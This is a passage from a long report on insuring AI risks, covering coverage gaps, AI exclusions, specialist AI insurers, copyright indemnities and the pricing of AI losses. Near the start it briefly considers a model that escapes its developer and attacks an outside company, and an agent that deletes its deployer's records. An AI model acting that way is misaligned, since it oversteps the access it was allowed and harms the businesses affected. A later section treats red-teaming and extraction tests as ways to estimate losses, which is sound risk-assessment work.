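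| Developer's directors and officers policy | Possibly, if shareholders sue over poor oversight | Berkley's exclusion would probably remove the cover |
| Either company's crime policy | Only if the model took money or property | Whether theft requires a human thief |

The outside company's cyber insurer is most likely to pay first. With a retention of $250,000, it would pay $2.75 million and could then try to recover that amount from the developer. The liability caps in developers' standard contracts might not protect the developer, because the outside company may never have been its customer.

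The insurer might argue that the model was not a person and so could not be an unauthorised user. This argument is weak, because it would also exclude self-spreading malware, which cyber policies commonly cover. The outside company had not given the model permission, which should be enough to make the access unauthorised.

The question is harder when an agent damages the business that deployed it. Saini notes that agents sometimes use access people have given them. If a company's own agent deletes its customer records with a valid password, nobody has broken in, so the company would need a policy that also covers system failures or mistakes by authorised users. To claim for a user's mistake, it would have to show that an agent counts as a user.

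Intent creates a similar difficulty for the developer, because liability policies generally exclude deliberate wrongdoing by the policyholder. If only people's intentions count, the developer did not intend the attack. An insurer could instead compare the model to an employee, but many policies protect a company when an employee does wrong without its leaders' knowledge. The developer's position would be weaker after a second incident, since the insurer could argue that the company had expected another escape. Trout and colleagues think traditional policies do not adequately address harm that an agent causes against its developer's wishes.

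### Whether insurers are retreating

CSIS argues that insurers are regulating AI by withdrawing cover, and that many businesses will treat an activity they cannot insure as if the law prohibited it. By contrast, the law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because silent cover already exists and express cover will grow as cyber insurance did. They put the American cyber insurance market at $16.6 billion.

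The two sides agree that most existing policies cover at least some AI losses, but they disagree about what will happen as those policies come up for renewal. Silent cover is weak evidence for optimism, because the new exclusions can remove it. The growth of cyber insurance is better evidence, but CSIS estimates that it took about 20 years, and businesses could have large uninsured losses while AI insurance develops.

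Abraham and Sharkey make a stronger point when they argue for considering each category of AI liability separately. A problem with insuring one kind of AI loss need not affect cover for injuries or property damage. The ISO forms fit this approach because they let an insurer exclude defamation claims and still cover accidents, but Berkley's wording treats every use of AI alike.

Kenneally (2026) disputes the optimists' premise in *Artificial Insurance*, finding that even the most relevant cyber and technology policies leave businesses exposed to significant AI-specific harms. If so, those businesses have gaps in their cover even if their insurers add no exclusions.

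Brokers object mainly to broad exclusions. John Doyle, the chief executive of Marsh, told analysts in October 2026 that they could create "real confusion and uncertainty", and noted that there had been very few claims so far. Saini reports that Doyle's colleague Nick Studer argued that insurers will find it impossible to separate AI from the other causes of many losses. Marsh earns money by arranging cover, so it has an interest in keeping policies broad, but the balcony example shows that Studer's concern is reasonable. Insurers can point to an estimate by Wolfe Research, quoted by CSIS, that consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits against American businesses in 2025, up 140 percent in a year. Many of those suits may never become insurance claims, but insurers can't assume that when they set next year's premiums.

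Lam defends exclusions, arguing that they can keep insurers in the market. He told Jergler that an underwriter who cannot exclude one uncertain risk might refuse the customer altogether. With an exclusion, a contractor would lose its AI cover but keep its insurance for ordinary accidents. Lyons expects disputes over how much the new exclusions remove. The effect on businesses will also depend on whether they can buy the lost cover elsewhere. In August 2026 Rosanes reported that no insurer in the admitted market, where state regulators oversee policy wording, sold a replacement for the cover that the ISO forms remove.

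## Insurance sold specifically for AI failures

A business that loses AI cover under its standard policies can try to buy it from a small group of specialists. They sell affirmative cover, which is insurance that expressly includes AI losses. Standalone policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million and cost from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, which cites The Information.

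These products pay out for different events. The table applies each kind of product to the earlier example of an airline that owes 10,000 passengers CAD 6.5 million because its chatbot misled them.

| What triggers payment | Sellers | Would the airline recover anything? |
|---|---|---|
| A model's measured performance falls below an agreed level | Munich Re, Mosaic | Only if the chatbot's error rate exceeded that level |
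| Someone makes a claim against the customer | Armilla, AIUC, Testudo | Probably, above the retention |
| A cyber event involves AI | Coalition | Probably not, because nobody attacked the airline |
| The usual trigger of an existing policy, extended to AI | CFC, AXA XL | Only if that policy covers passengers' financial losses |

### How Munich Re insures a model's accuracy

The German reinsurer Munich Re issued its first AI policy in 2018, for a fraud-detection model, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. It now sells such cover under the name aiSure. In the version for AI vendors, the vendor guarantees its model's performance to customers. If the model falls short, Munich Re pays for their losses, and nobody has to prove carelessness because the guarantee is for a result.

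Munich Re first checks how the vendor built the model for weaknesses such as unrepresentative training data. It then uses records of past performance to estimate how likely the model is to underperform. A vendor with a new product and no such records will find this cover hard to get.

The two sides next agree on a metric and a threshold. Dennis Bertram of Mosaic, a specialist insurer that sells aiSure cover, gave examples in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. The guarantee might be that a property valuation model comes within 10 percent of the final sale price, or that a fraud model catches at least 98 percent of fraudulent transactions.

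The threshold has to allow for chance. According to Emerj, which interviewed Munich Re's Michael Berger, the company estimates how likely the metric is to take different values. A model with a true error rate of 2 percent averages 20 errors per 1,000 decisions, but it will make more than 20 about 44 percent of the time by chance alone. Over 1 million decisions, chance typically moves the error rate by only about 0.01 percentage points, so a large increase means something has changed.

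While the policy is in force, the vendor or its customer compares the model's predictions with what happened. This is easy when the outcome is soon known, as when cardholders report fraud that a model missed. But a lender can check a property valuation against a sale price only if the property sells.

To illustrate how a payout might work, suppose an insured model makes 1 million decisions in a year and gets 3.5 percent of them wrong. The agreed error rate is 2 percent, and each error costs $40.

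| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Errors within the agreed rate | 1,000,000 × 2% | 20,000 |
| Errors observed | 1,000,000 × 3.5% | 35,000 |
| Excess errors | 35,000 − 20,000 | 15,000 |
| Loss before the retention | 15,000 × $40 | $600,000 |

With a retention of $100,000, the insurer would pay $500,000. The first 20,000 errors cost another $800,000, which the policy does not cover because both sides expected them. If the model's error rate had stayed at 1.9 percent but one error had cost $5 million, a policy with this trigger would have paid nothing. Munich Re therefore describes its AI insurance as suited to frequent, small losses.

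A model that passed its tests can still get worse. Slides published by the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) distinguish two causes. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when a bank starts using a fraud model in a new country. In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and the right answer changes, perhaps because criminals learn to make their purchases look ordinary.

Generative AI is harder to insure this way because a question can have many acceptable answers. Munich Re's February 2024 white paper *Insuring Generative AI* proposes tying each evaluation to one task, restricting what users can ask, and defining in advance what counts as a false or harmful answer. Testers then need a representative sample of questions.

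Many vendors also build on a foundation model that another company can change without warning. Under the terms described in the white paper, Munich Re can respond by pausing the cover, adjusting the threshold or changing the price. Pausing could remove most of the policy's value. If an update to the foundation model had caused the jump to 3.5 percent in the example, and Munich Re had paused the cover after a month, the vendor would have had to pay for the other eleven months of excess errors.

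Businesses can also insure models they use themselves. Munich Re illustrates its *aiSelf* policy with a bank that replaces its property valuers with AI. Munich Re would pay if the AI made a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. To establish what a human would have done, the policy would need a benchmark, such as the error rate of the bank's former valuers.

Mosaic offers coverage of up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars to AI developers and vendors worldwide, according to Mixides (2026) in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*. Mosaic handles the underwriting.

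### Policies that pay when someone makes a claim

Armilla, AIUC and Testudo sell liability cover for AI, while Coalition, CFC and AXA XL add AI cover to policies their customers already buy. The table shows these products as of late 2026. Testudo's limit is the least certain figure, because it comes from AgentInsured (2026), a little-known website about AI insurance.

| Seller | Intended buyers | Limit | Who carries the risk |
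|---|---|---|---|
| Armilla | AI vendors and businesses that use AI | $25 million for all claims combined | Lloyd's underwriters, including Chaucer, Axis Capital and Convex |
| AIUC | Companies that sell AI agents | $50 million | Insurers that its launch announcement did not name |
| Testudo | Mid-sized and large businesses that use generative AI | About $9.25 million | Lloyd's-backed insurers, including Atrium and QBE |
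| Coalition | Its cyber customers | That of the cyber policy, or a sublimit | The insurer behind the cyber policy |
| CFC | Customers for seven of its product lines | That of the underlying policy, or a sublimit | The insurer behind the underlying policy |
| AXA XL | Cyber customers with their own generative AI projects | That of the cyber policy, or a sublimit | AXA XL |

Armilla is a managing general agent, a firm that designs policies and selects customers while other companies pay the claims. Those companies operate at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers share unusual risks. Armilla first sold performance warranties, then announced its liability policy in April 2025 (Armilla, 2025). At launch, only American businesses could buy the policy, though it covered claims worldwide, according to InsurTech Analyst's *Chaucer and Armilla AI launch pioneering AI liability insurance*.

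In January 2026 Armilla (2026) raised its limit to $25 million and listed six kinds of covered loss:

- financial harm to others from false answers or declining accuracy
- harmful outputs, such as defamation or leaked trade secrets
- wrong decisions by AI agents
- privacy leaks that did not involve a break-in
- damage to other people's property
- investigations under AI laws, including any fines that the law allows an insurer to pay

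Armilla calls this "all risks" cover, but every item on the list involves either an investigation or a claim by an outsider. None clearly covers a retailer whose pricing agent sells goods for a tenth of their value, since only the retailer loses money. Performance cover could pay for this loss if the retailer and the insurer had agreed on a suitable metric.

In February 2026, Armilla and Chaucer launched Vanguard AI, a package that combines Chaucer's cyber and technology errors and omissions cover with Armilla's AI policy. It sets rules in advance for dividing a loss between the policies. A customer that buys its policies separately may have to wait while the insurers argue over which policy should pay.

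AIUC sells insurance to AI companies that want to reassure business customers, and requires them to pass an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, is insured against data leaks and against financial losses caused by false answers. The "first" in that title is an overstatement, since Armilla's policy already covered mistakes by AI agents.

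Outsiders cannot easily judge how well AIUC's $50 million limit is backed. Fortune (2025) reported that the company started with $15 million from investors, including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann, which would not be enough to pay a $50 million claim. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* quotes AIUC's assurance that "the world's most trusted insurers" stand behind its policies but names none of them. A buyer should be able to identify the insurer from the policy, which normally names it.

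Testudo, another managing general agent, started underwriting in January 2026. CSIS reports that Testudo developed its policy with MIT and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, and that the policy covers litigation on a claims-made basis. This means the policy in force when someone sues has to pay, even if the AI made its mistake in an earlier year. A customer that cancels could therefore lose cover for mistakes that nobody has sued over yet.

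Leung and colleagues compared these products by counting how many of their 55 AI threats each seller claimed to cover in its public materials. AIUC scored 44, Coalition's cyber endorsement 41, Armilla 30, Testudo 22 and aiSure 12. The scores partly reflect vague wording, because a broad phrase such as "AI agent failure" can match many threats. aiSure scored low because its promise is narrower, which also makes it easier to check.

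### Cyber cover and extensions to existing policies

Coalition, a cyber insurer, has included AI wording in its standard policy since 2025, according to Leung and colleagues. In December 2025 it added an endorsement for deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images of people. It pays for the response to a deepfake but may not cover money that an employee is tricked into sending. The customer may still have to claim that loss under its crime or cyber policy.

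AXA XL introduced its generative AI endorsement in October 2024. It covers data poisoning (tampering with the data used to train a model), using material without the necessary rights, and violations of the EU's AI Act. CSIS points out that the endorsement covers only companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, so it would not cover a law firm whose staff use ChatGPT.

CSIS goes further and concludes that most of the specialist market does not cover users of other companies' models, including most small businesses, but its own descriptions give little support for this. Testudo designed its policy for businesses that use generative AI, most of which rely on other companies' models. Armilla also sells to such businesses, and Munich Re's subsidiary HSB launched AI liability cover for small businesses in March 2026. Small businesses have fewer choices than large ones, but AXA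 XL's restriction does not apply to the whole market.

CFC, a specialist insurer based in London, added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* says these include its technology errors and omissions policies. An extension like this can prevent an argument over whether an AI mistake counts as a professional error. It doesn't necessarily provide more money, because AI claims may share one limit with every other claim under the policy. Jia and colleagues found that insurers often attach sublimits or conditions to such extensions.

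Even an insurer that sells AI cover may not say publicly which policy pays for which loss. In September 2026, a report by AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM described four situations that involve different policies: a deepfake payment fraud, an AI-related data breach, a faulty output that harms someone else, and an outage at an AI provider. Hinton (2026) notes in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* that the report does not match these situations to particular policies.

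### China's state-backed programme

The Chinese government is encouraging insurers to cover new technology. On March 2, 2026, four national agencies issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology, with AI among the priorities. According to CSIS, the guidelines call for a national system of risk reserves (money set aside for future losses) and name three regions for the first pilots: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta and the Greater Bay Area around Hong Kong.

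The state-controlled People's Insurance Company of China (PICC) had already begun to insure content made by generative AI. Its pilot policies cover claims over intellectual property, the use of a person's likeness and damage to reputation. They are narrower than Armilla's and would not cover a company for bad financial advice its chatbot gave a customer.

CSIS expects an insurance shortage in the United States and argues that this programme will spare Chinese companies from one. It reports that Chinese premiums for technology insurance grew about 44 percent in 2025, compared with about 7.4 percent for the whole insurance industry. But that growth came before the guidelines and included insurance for fields such as quantum technology and biomanufacturing, so the figures do not show how many Chinese businesses have bought AI cover or whether their policy limits are adequate.

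### Stated demand and actual sales

The best-known evidence of demand is still the February 2025 survey by Jia and colleagues, in which more than 90 percent of insurance buyers saw a need for generative AI cover. The survey included only respondents whose organisations already used generative AI and had bought or renewed insurance within three years. Such organisations are more likely to want cover than businesses in general.

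More than 60 percent of companies with over 50 employees believed that their existing insurance already covered generative AI risks. Jia and colleagues treat this belief as one of their two measures of demand, but a company that thinks it has cover may see no reason to buy more. The belief may also be wrong. Hinton (2026) reports in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* that RAND researchers who read insurers' regulatory filings found in September 2026 that most insurers had not said whether they covered AI losses.

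Over 70 percent of medium-sized and large companies said they would pay at least 10 percent more in premiums for AI cover, compared with less than 40 percent of companies with fewer than 50 employees. For a company that pays $40,000 for its existing policies, agreeing to this means paying at least $4,000 more. The same company may still be unwilling to pay $30,000 for a separate AI policy, or to accept the retention, exclusions and audit that might come with one.

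The survey also offers limited support for standalone AI policies. Respondents most often wanted insurers to add generative AI risks to cyber policies, and just over 40 percent saw potential for a separate AI policy. Armilla's sales page nonetheless cites the 90 percent figure as evidence of a need for "dedicated coverage".

Actual sales appear to be much lower than these answers suggest. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, said in November 2026, without giving a count, that most companies had not bought AI-specific policies (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). There are no public totals for AI policies sold, premiums collected or claims paid.

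Buyers can compare the sellers' limits and promises, but they cannot yet check how often the sellers pay, even from the sellers' own statements. Armilla says it has carried out more than 500 AI evaluations, but that is not a count of policies sold. Bertram told The Royal Gazette that performance cover of the kind Mosaic sells already had claims experience, but did not say how many customers had claimed or how much they had received.

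## Insuring copyright and other infringement claims over generative AI

Copyright owners who sue over generative AI mainly allege that a developer copied their work to train a model, or that someone used a model to produce something too close to it. According to Law360's *Anthropic Pilfered Elvis Presley Songs To Train AI, Suit Says*, the owners of copyrights in 274 songs recorded by Elvis Presley sued Anthropic for nearly $50 million in October 2026. They allege that Anthropic trained on the lyrics and enabled its chatbot Claude to generate infringing material.

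A business that publishes AI output can also be sued over it, and this risk is fairly easy to insure. Suppose a marketing agency publishes 5,000 AI-generated images a year, and one image in 50,000 leads to a claim that costs $120,000, including legal defence. The agency's expected loss is $12,000 a year. An insurer with 1,000 such customers would expect about 100 claims a year, mostly from unrelated copyright owners. The insurer could also require each agency to search for similar images before publishing.

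Training claims are much harder to insure. One decision about which files to copy can affect hundreds of thousands of works, and insurers have few developers across which to spread the loss. The copying has often happened before the developer buys the policy, so the insurer has to predict how a court will judge a past act. The law is also unsettled. *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) quotes the company's prospectus as saying that courts have not authoritatively resolved how copyright law applies to training.

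### Which policies might pay

| Policy | A customer sued over an output | A developer sued over training |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial general liability | Only if the output appeared in the customer's own advertisement | Almost certainly not |
| Media liability | Probably, if the policy covers that kind of content | Doubtful, because training is not publication |
| Technology errors and omissions | Possibly, if the customer sells software or technology services | Possibly, unless the policy excludes infringement or earlier acts |
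| Specialist infringement policy | Yes, if the insurer agreed to cover that use | Only on individually negotiated terms |
| AI-specific policy | If the wording includes infringement | Rarely |

General liability policies cover "personal and advertising injury", but the standard American form excludes most intellectual property claims. The exception is for copying someone's copyrighted work, slogan or trade dress (the distinctive look of a product) in the policyholder's own advertisement. A furniture maker whose AI-written brochure copies a rival's text could therefore be covered, but a company that sells a game with copied artwork would not be. The form also excludes businesses that work in advertising, publishing or providing internet content from this cover, which would rule out marketing agencies and probably most AI developers.

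The new AI exclusions can remove the remaining cover. The furniture maker would lose its cover for the brochure if its insurer attached either of the two ISO forms that apply to advertising injury.

Media liability policies suit publishers, broadcasters and advertising agencies better, because infringement is one of the main risks these policies cover. Leung and colleagues list them among the older policies that may contain silent AI cover. But media insurers commonly expect customers to get permission for the material they use, and an agency cannot tell whose photographs contributed to an AI-generated image. An insurer that wants to keep these customers will have to decide what checks to accept instead.

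Technology errors and omissions policies often cover copyright claims over software but exclude patent and trade secret claims. Such a policy might pay if a software company used a coding assistant that reproduced someone else's program in a product for a client. Specialist infringement policies can cover patent claims, but the underwriter usually examines the customer's product and excludes disputes the customer already knows about. An underwriter insuring a developer against claims over model training would need records of where the developer got its data.

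Leung and colleagues, relying on marketing materials, associate the AI-specific cover sold by Tokio Marine Kiln and CFC with intellectual property and technology errors. AXA XL's endorsement comes closer than most to covering training because it includes the use of material without the necessary rights. Armilla's list of covered losses does not mention copyright.

Even the largest AI-specific limit, about $50 million, would be ample for the agency's $120,000 claim, but the Presley lawsuit alone could exhaust it.

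### When the policyholder knew

Insurers can cover accidental copyright infringement, but they generally refuse to pay for deliberate infringement. The standard general liability form excludes advertising injury that the policyholder caused while knowing that its act would violate someone's rights. If an agency's employee asks a model to copy a competitor's photograph with a few changes, the insurer could use the saved prompt as evidence of that knowledge and deny coverage.

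Many professional policies apply this exclusion only after a final court judgment establishes deliberate wrongdoing. Until then the insurer pays for the defence, and a settlement may prevent such a judgment. But California law bars insurers from paying for losses caused by a policyholder's wilful act, even if the policy would cover them.

The largest copyright awards are therefore the hardest to insure. American courts can award up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, and up to $25,000 for each violation of the rules against removing copyright information. Those maximums, applied once to each of the 274 Presley songs, total $47.95 million, close to the amount the owners want. An insurer would have good grounds to contest covering an award calculated that way.

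A developer can answer that it honestly believed the law allowed it to train on the material. Anthropic takes this position in its prospectus, citing fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission. The argument is weaker if the developer downloaded the material from a pirate site. An insurer may also argue that a settlement only replaces licence fees, which are an ordinary cost of business.

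### What developers promise their customers

Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic promise to defend business customers against some infringement claims and pay the resulting damages. Such a promise, called an indemnity, works much like liability insurance, except that the customer pays no separate premium. The table describes the promises as the companies introduced them, so a customer has to check its own contract for the terms that apply.

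| Developer | Introduced | Main conditions and exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | September 2023 | The customer must use a paid product, keep its filters on and not try to infringe. Customers building on OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud must take further precautions, such as testing |
| Google | October 2023 | Covers claims over training data and over outputs. Excludes intentional infringement and customers who ignore tools such as source citations |
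| OpenAI | November 2023 | Excludes outputs the customer changed or should have known were infringing, and customers who disabled safety features |
| Anthropic | January 2024 | Excludes the customer's own inputs and changes, and uses the customer should have known were infringing |

These promises generally do not cover people who use free consumer products. They also tend to exclude trademark claims over how a customer uses an output in business. If the agency generates a logo that resembles another company's, it will probably have to rely on its own insurance.

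The exclusion for changed outputs could matter even more, because designers routinely edit what a model produces. If the agency crops an image and adds a client's slogan, the developer could argue that the edit caused the infringement. The agency could reply that the copied part came straight from the model. The agency's own insurer might have to pay for the defence while the two sides argue.

Insurance can also apply where an indemnity fails. OpenAI and Anthropic exclude from their indemnities cases in which the customer should have known that it was infringing, whereas the exclusion in a general liability policy requires actual knowledge. An agency that carelessly missed an obvious resemblance could lose the indemnity but still be covered by its insurance.

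An indemnity lowers the cost of insuring the customer, because an insurer that pays a claim can seek repayment from the developer. If the insurer in the example expected to recover 60 percent of its costs, the expected loss on the agency's policy would fall from $12,000 to $4,800 a year. Since the usual liability caps generally don't apply to these indemnities, the insurer would have good reason to require the agency to keep the developer's filters on.

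Even an uncapped indemnity is worth only what the developer can pay. Regulators require insurers to hold capital against the claims they may have to pay, but no such rule applies to a developer's indemnity. A ruling that training on copyrighted work is unlawful could also leave the developer owing large damages of its own just as customers ask it to pay theirs.

All four companies are defendants in copyright suits. The music publishing arms of Sony and Warner sued Anthropic in August 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Sony, Warner Music Sue Anthropic Over Songs Used in AI Training* (2026). Two newspapers sued OpenAI and Microsoft in September, according to Claims Journal's *Seattle Times, Newsday Sue OpenAI, Microsoft, Alleging Copyright Infringement* (2026).

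This credit risk currently looks small for ordinary claims. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. A thousand claims like the agency's would cost $120 million, less than 0.1 percent of that. But Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so the money on hand is not a reserve for customers' claims. The same indemnity from a start-up with a few million dollars would be worth much less.

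The developer usually also controls the defence, and may want to fight for a favourable precedent when the customer would prefer a quick settlement. Customers can have similar conflicts with their own insurers, but a developer with many pending suits has more at stake in the precedent.

### Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over books that Anthropic had copied to build a library and train its models. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that the training was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over about 482,000 books, without admitting liability.

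The amount per book could have been very different, because American law lets a copyright owner claim damages within a fixed range for each work without proving an actual loss.

| Amount per book | Total for 482,000 books |
|---|---|
| $750 (the usual minimum) | $0.36 billion |
| About $3,100 (the settlement) | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 (the maximum without wilful infringement) | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 (the maximum for wilful infringement) | $72.3 billion |

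The highest total is 200 times the lowest, so even an underwriter who knew exactly how many books Anthropic had copied would have had little basis for setting a price.

The settlement released claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed books, but not claims over Claude's outputs. It did not license future training or protect Anthropic from claims by the owners of other works, such as the music publishers.

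Anthropic appears to have paid most or all of the settlement itself. CSIS reported in September 2026 that the company was paying from its balance sheet and was reportedly considering using investors' money for future settlements. Sellers, writing after Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) appeared on October 26, reports that insurance did not fully cover the settlement, so insurers may have paid part of it or nothing.

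Even a generous contribution from insurers would probably have met only a small share of the settlement. CSIS reports that OpenAI has about $300 million of cover. If Anthropic had bought the same amount and its insurers had paid in full, they would have met 20 percent of the settlement.

The prospectus also contains a broader warning that the company's policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". Zeballos-Roig, in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, makes clear that this warning concerns harm from AI incidents, so it is not evidence of how insurers responded to the authors' claims.

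Anthropic could spread the cost over time. *Anthropic IPO Preview* cites a report by the authors' lawyers that the company made the first of two $450 million payments on August 19, 2026. The second is due by September 25, 2027, or 30 days after a qualifying funding event, whichever comes first. A stock market listing might count as such an event.

Anthropic also grew quickly enough to manage the debt. Its revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026), so the settlement equaled about a third of that year's revenue. Anthropic later took in $11.5 billion in one quarter. A developer that owed the same amount without that growth or access to investors might have gone bankrupt, leaving its customers' indemnities worth little.

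### Disputes with insurers

No court case between a generative AI developer and its insurers over copyright cover is widely known, and the closest examples involve other technology businesses. Cox Enterprises is suing two insurers over more than $15 million that it spent defending and settling a lawsuit about internet customers' illegal downloads, according to Law360's *Cox, Insurers Battle For Early Win In Media Coverage Suit*. An AI developer sued over its users' outputs would be in a similar position, since the claim would concern what its customers did with its service.

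A very broad exclusion may fail in court if it conflicts with cover that the policy expressly grants. In *Citizens Insurance v. Wynndalco* (2023), a federal appeals court held that an insurer had to defend a company that had helped Chicago's police get access to Clearview AI's facial recognition database. The underlying claims concerned privacy, and the insurer relied on an exclusion for violations of laws about collecting or distributing information. The court found the exclusion ambiguous because, read literally, it would also have removed the policy's express cover for copyright infringement in advertisements.

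An Illinois appeals court rejected that reasoning later the same year, so policyholders cannot rely on it. It would also help them little against the ISO forms, which leave cover in place for advertisements made without generative AI.

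## Pricing AI risk without a loss history

Companies that sell AI cover have very few past claims to guide their prices. For familiar risks, insurers start with their records. An insurer of shops might find 1,000 claims for burst pipes, costing $12 million in total, over 50,000 policy-years (a policy-year is one policy in force for one year). The frequency is 1,000 ÷ 50,000, or 2 percent a year, and the severity, or average cost of a claim, is $12,000. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of $240 per shop each year, which is the starting point for the premium.

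### Why the usual method fails

The shop insurer can trust its $240 estimate because it has many claims. If the standard deviation of claim sizes is twice their average, the typical error in the estimate is √(5 ÷ number of claims), or about 7 percent for 1,000 claims. With only ten claims it is about 71 percent, so the same method could easily produce $100 or $400.

An insurer also has to know how bad a single year could be. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) sets out the standard calculation and applies it to software subscriptions with a usage cap. For each customer, a computer draws a random number of events and a random cost for each one, then adds up the costs and cuts off the total at the cap, much as a policy limit does. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large a reserve the seller needs to keep the chance of a shortfall below a chosen level. The result depends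 on the assumed distributions of event counts and costs, which an insurer normally estimates from its past claims.

The spread of costs is especially hard to estimate for AI. False statements to the public are just one kind of mistake, yet the amounts range from a CAD 812 award against Air Canada to a $110 million demand in a defamation claim against Google over its AI search summaries, which CSIS cites. A few very large losses can dominate the average. If, out of every 1,000 claims, 990 cost $10,000, nine cost $1 million and one costs $1 billion, the average is about $1.02 million. An insurer that has not yet seen a $1 billion claim would estimate the average at about $19,000, and after 500 claims there is still a 61 percent chance that it has not seen one.

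A policy limit makes this problem manageable. With a $10 million limit, the average payout in the example is $28,900, and the largest claim accounts for about a third of it, compared with 98 percent without a limit. This helps explain why insurers sell AI cover with low limits.

Claims data also arrives too slowly to keep up with AI. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete without help doubles about every four months. At that rate, if a lawsuit takes two years to settle, that length will have grown 64-fold before the insurer knows what the claim cost. Actuaries can adjust old repair bills for inflation, but it is unclear whether they should adjust old AI losses up or down. Trout and colleagues see signs that incidents are becoming rarer per unit of use while the worst ones are becoming more expensive.

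### What a short record can prove

A record without losses is weaker evidence than it may seem. If the true chance of a loss is p per year, the chance of n clean policy-years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the 95 percent upper bound on the yearly loss rate.

| Policy-years without a loss | Upper bound on the yearly loss rate | Upper bound on the expected loss, if a claim averages $1 million |
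|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | $100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | $10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $1,000 |

After 300 years without a claim, an insurer that charges $2,000 for this risk could still be collecting only a fifth of what it needs to pay claims. The bound assumes that the years are independent, but 300 customers who run the same model for one year are closer to a single trial. A recent year may also have no claims only because nobody has sued yet.

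When a customer has a record of its own, the insurer must decide how far to rely on it. Actuaries use a credibility weight, Z:

Z = n / (n + k)

Estimate = Z × customer's own average loss + (1 − Z) × class average

Here n is the number of years on record, and k is the variance of one customer's losses from year to year, which reflects luck, divided by the variance of the customers' true averages, which reflects real differences between them. If the standard deviations are $70,000 and $20,000, k is 70,000² ÷ 20,000², or about 12. A customer with three years without losses then has a Z of 3/(3 + 12), or 20 percent. If the class average is $20,000, the insurer's estimate for this customer falls only to $16,000.

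If a customer has just replaced its AI model, its past losses should count for even less. If only the latest year is relevant, Z is 1/13, or about 8 percent, and the estimate is about $18,500. The estimate then depends almost entirely on the class average, which for AI is itself mostly guesswork.

The kind of performance cover Munich Re sells largely avoids this difficulty. A fraud-detection model can make a million decisions a year that someone later checks, so the insurer can rely almost entirely on the model's own error rate.

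### When careful firms leave

Poor information about individual customers also leads to adverse selection. Suppose half the firms in a market are careful and expect $10,000 a year in AI losses, while the other half expect $50,000. The careful firms will pay at most $20,000 for cover. If the insurer can't tell the firms apart and charges them all the average of $30,000, ignoring expenses, the careful firms leave and the price rises to $50,000. The careful firms then go uninsured, even though they would have paid up to twice what it costs to cover them.

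An imperfect test could keep careful firms in the market. Suppose 90 percent of careful firms pass it, along with 20 percent of risky ones. The average expected loss among the firms that pass is about $17,300, and careful firms will buy at that price. If 40 percent of risky firms pass, the average rises to about $22,300 and the careful firms leave again. To keep them buying, the test has to fail at least 70 percent of the risky firms.

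Some evidence suggests that AI systems differ in ways a test can detect. Trout and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from several companies' models. The results varied widely between models of similar ability and age, apparently because their safeguards differed. An insurer that knew only how capable each model was would have missed this difference.

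### Using test results as claims data

Trout and colleagues propose using tests to estimate the missing figures. In a performance evaluation, testers run the customer's own system on typical tasks and count its failures, as a substitute for claim frequency. In red-teaming, they attack the system to find out how much damage it could do. The cost of similar human mistakes, such as bad financial advice, can also help estimate severity. Trout and colleagues outline a formula that multiplies severity, probability and the amount of use, then adjusts the result for the system's design, the customer's industry, accumulation risk and the insurer's profit margin.

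For example, a retailer's refund agent might make ten serious errors in 5,000 test cases, a rate of 0.2 percent.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors in a year | 400,000 refunds × 0.2% | 800 |
| Claims, if one error in 40 leads to one | 800 ÷ 40 | 20 |
| Expected loss, if a claim averages $2,500 | 20 × $2,500 | $50,000 |

With only ten errors observed, chance alone gives the expected loss a 95 percent range of roughly $24,000 to $92,000. More testing would narrow that range but would not show how many errors lead to claims. If one error in ten leads to a claim, rather than one in 40, the expected loss is $200,000. That share depends on how often people complain and what courts decide, so an insurer can learn it only from experience.

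The formula's adjustments could also count the same safeguard twice. A filter that blocks harmful answers already lowers the failure rate in testing, so a further discount for having the filter might make the premium too low.

Red-teaming is better at setting a lower bound on severity than an upper one, although Trout and colleagues say it sets an upper bound. A successful attack shows that a loss of a certain size is possible, but a larger one could still occur even if the red team fails to cause it. The 3/n rule does not help, because real attackers choose the methods most likely to work. Their success rate could exceed 1 percent even after a red team has failed 300 times.

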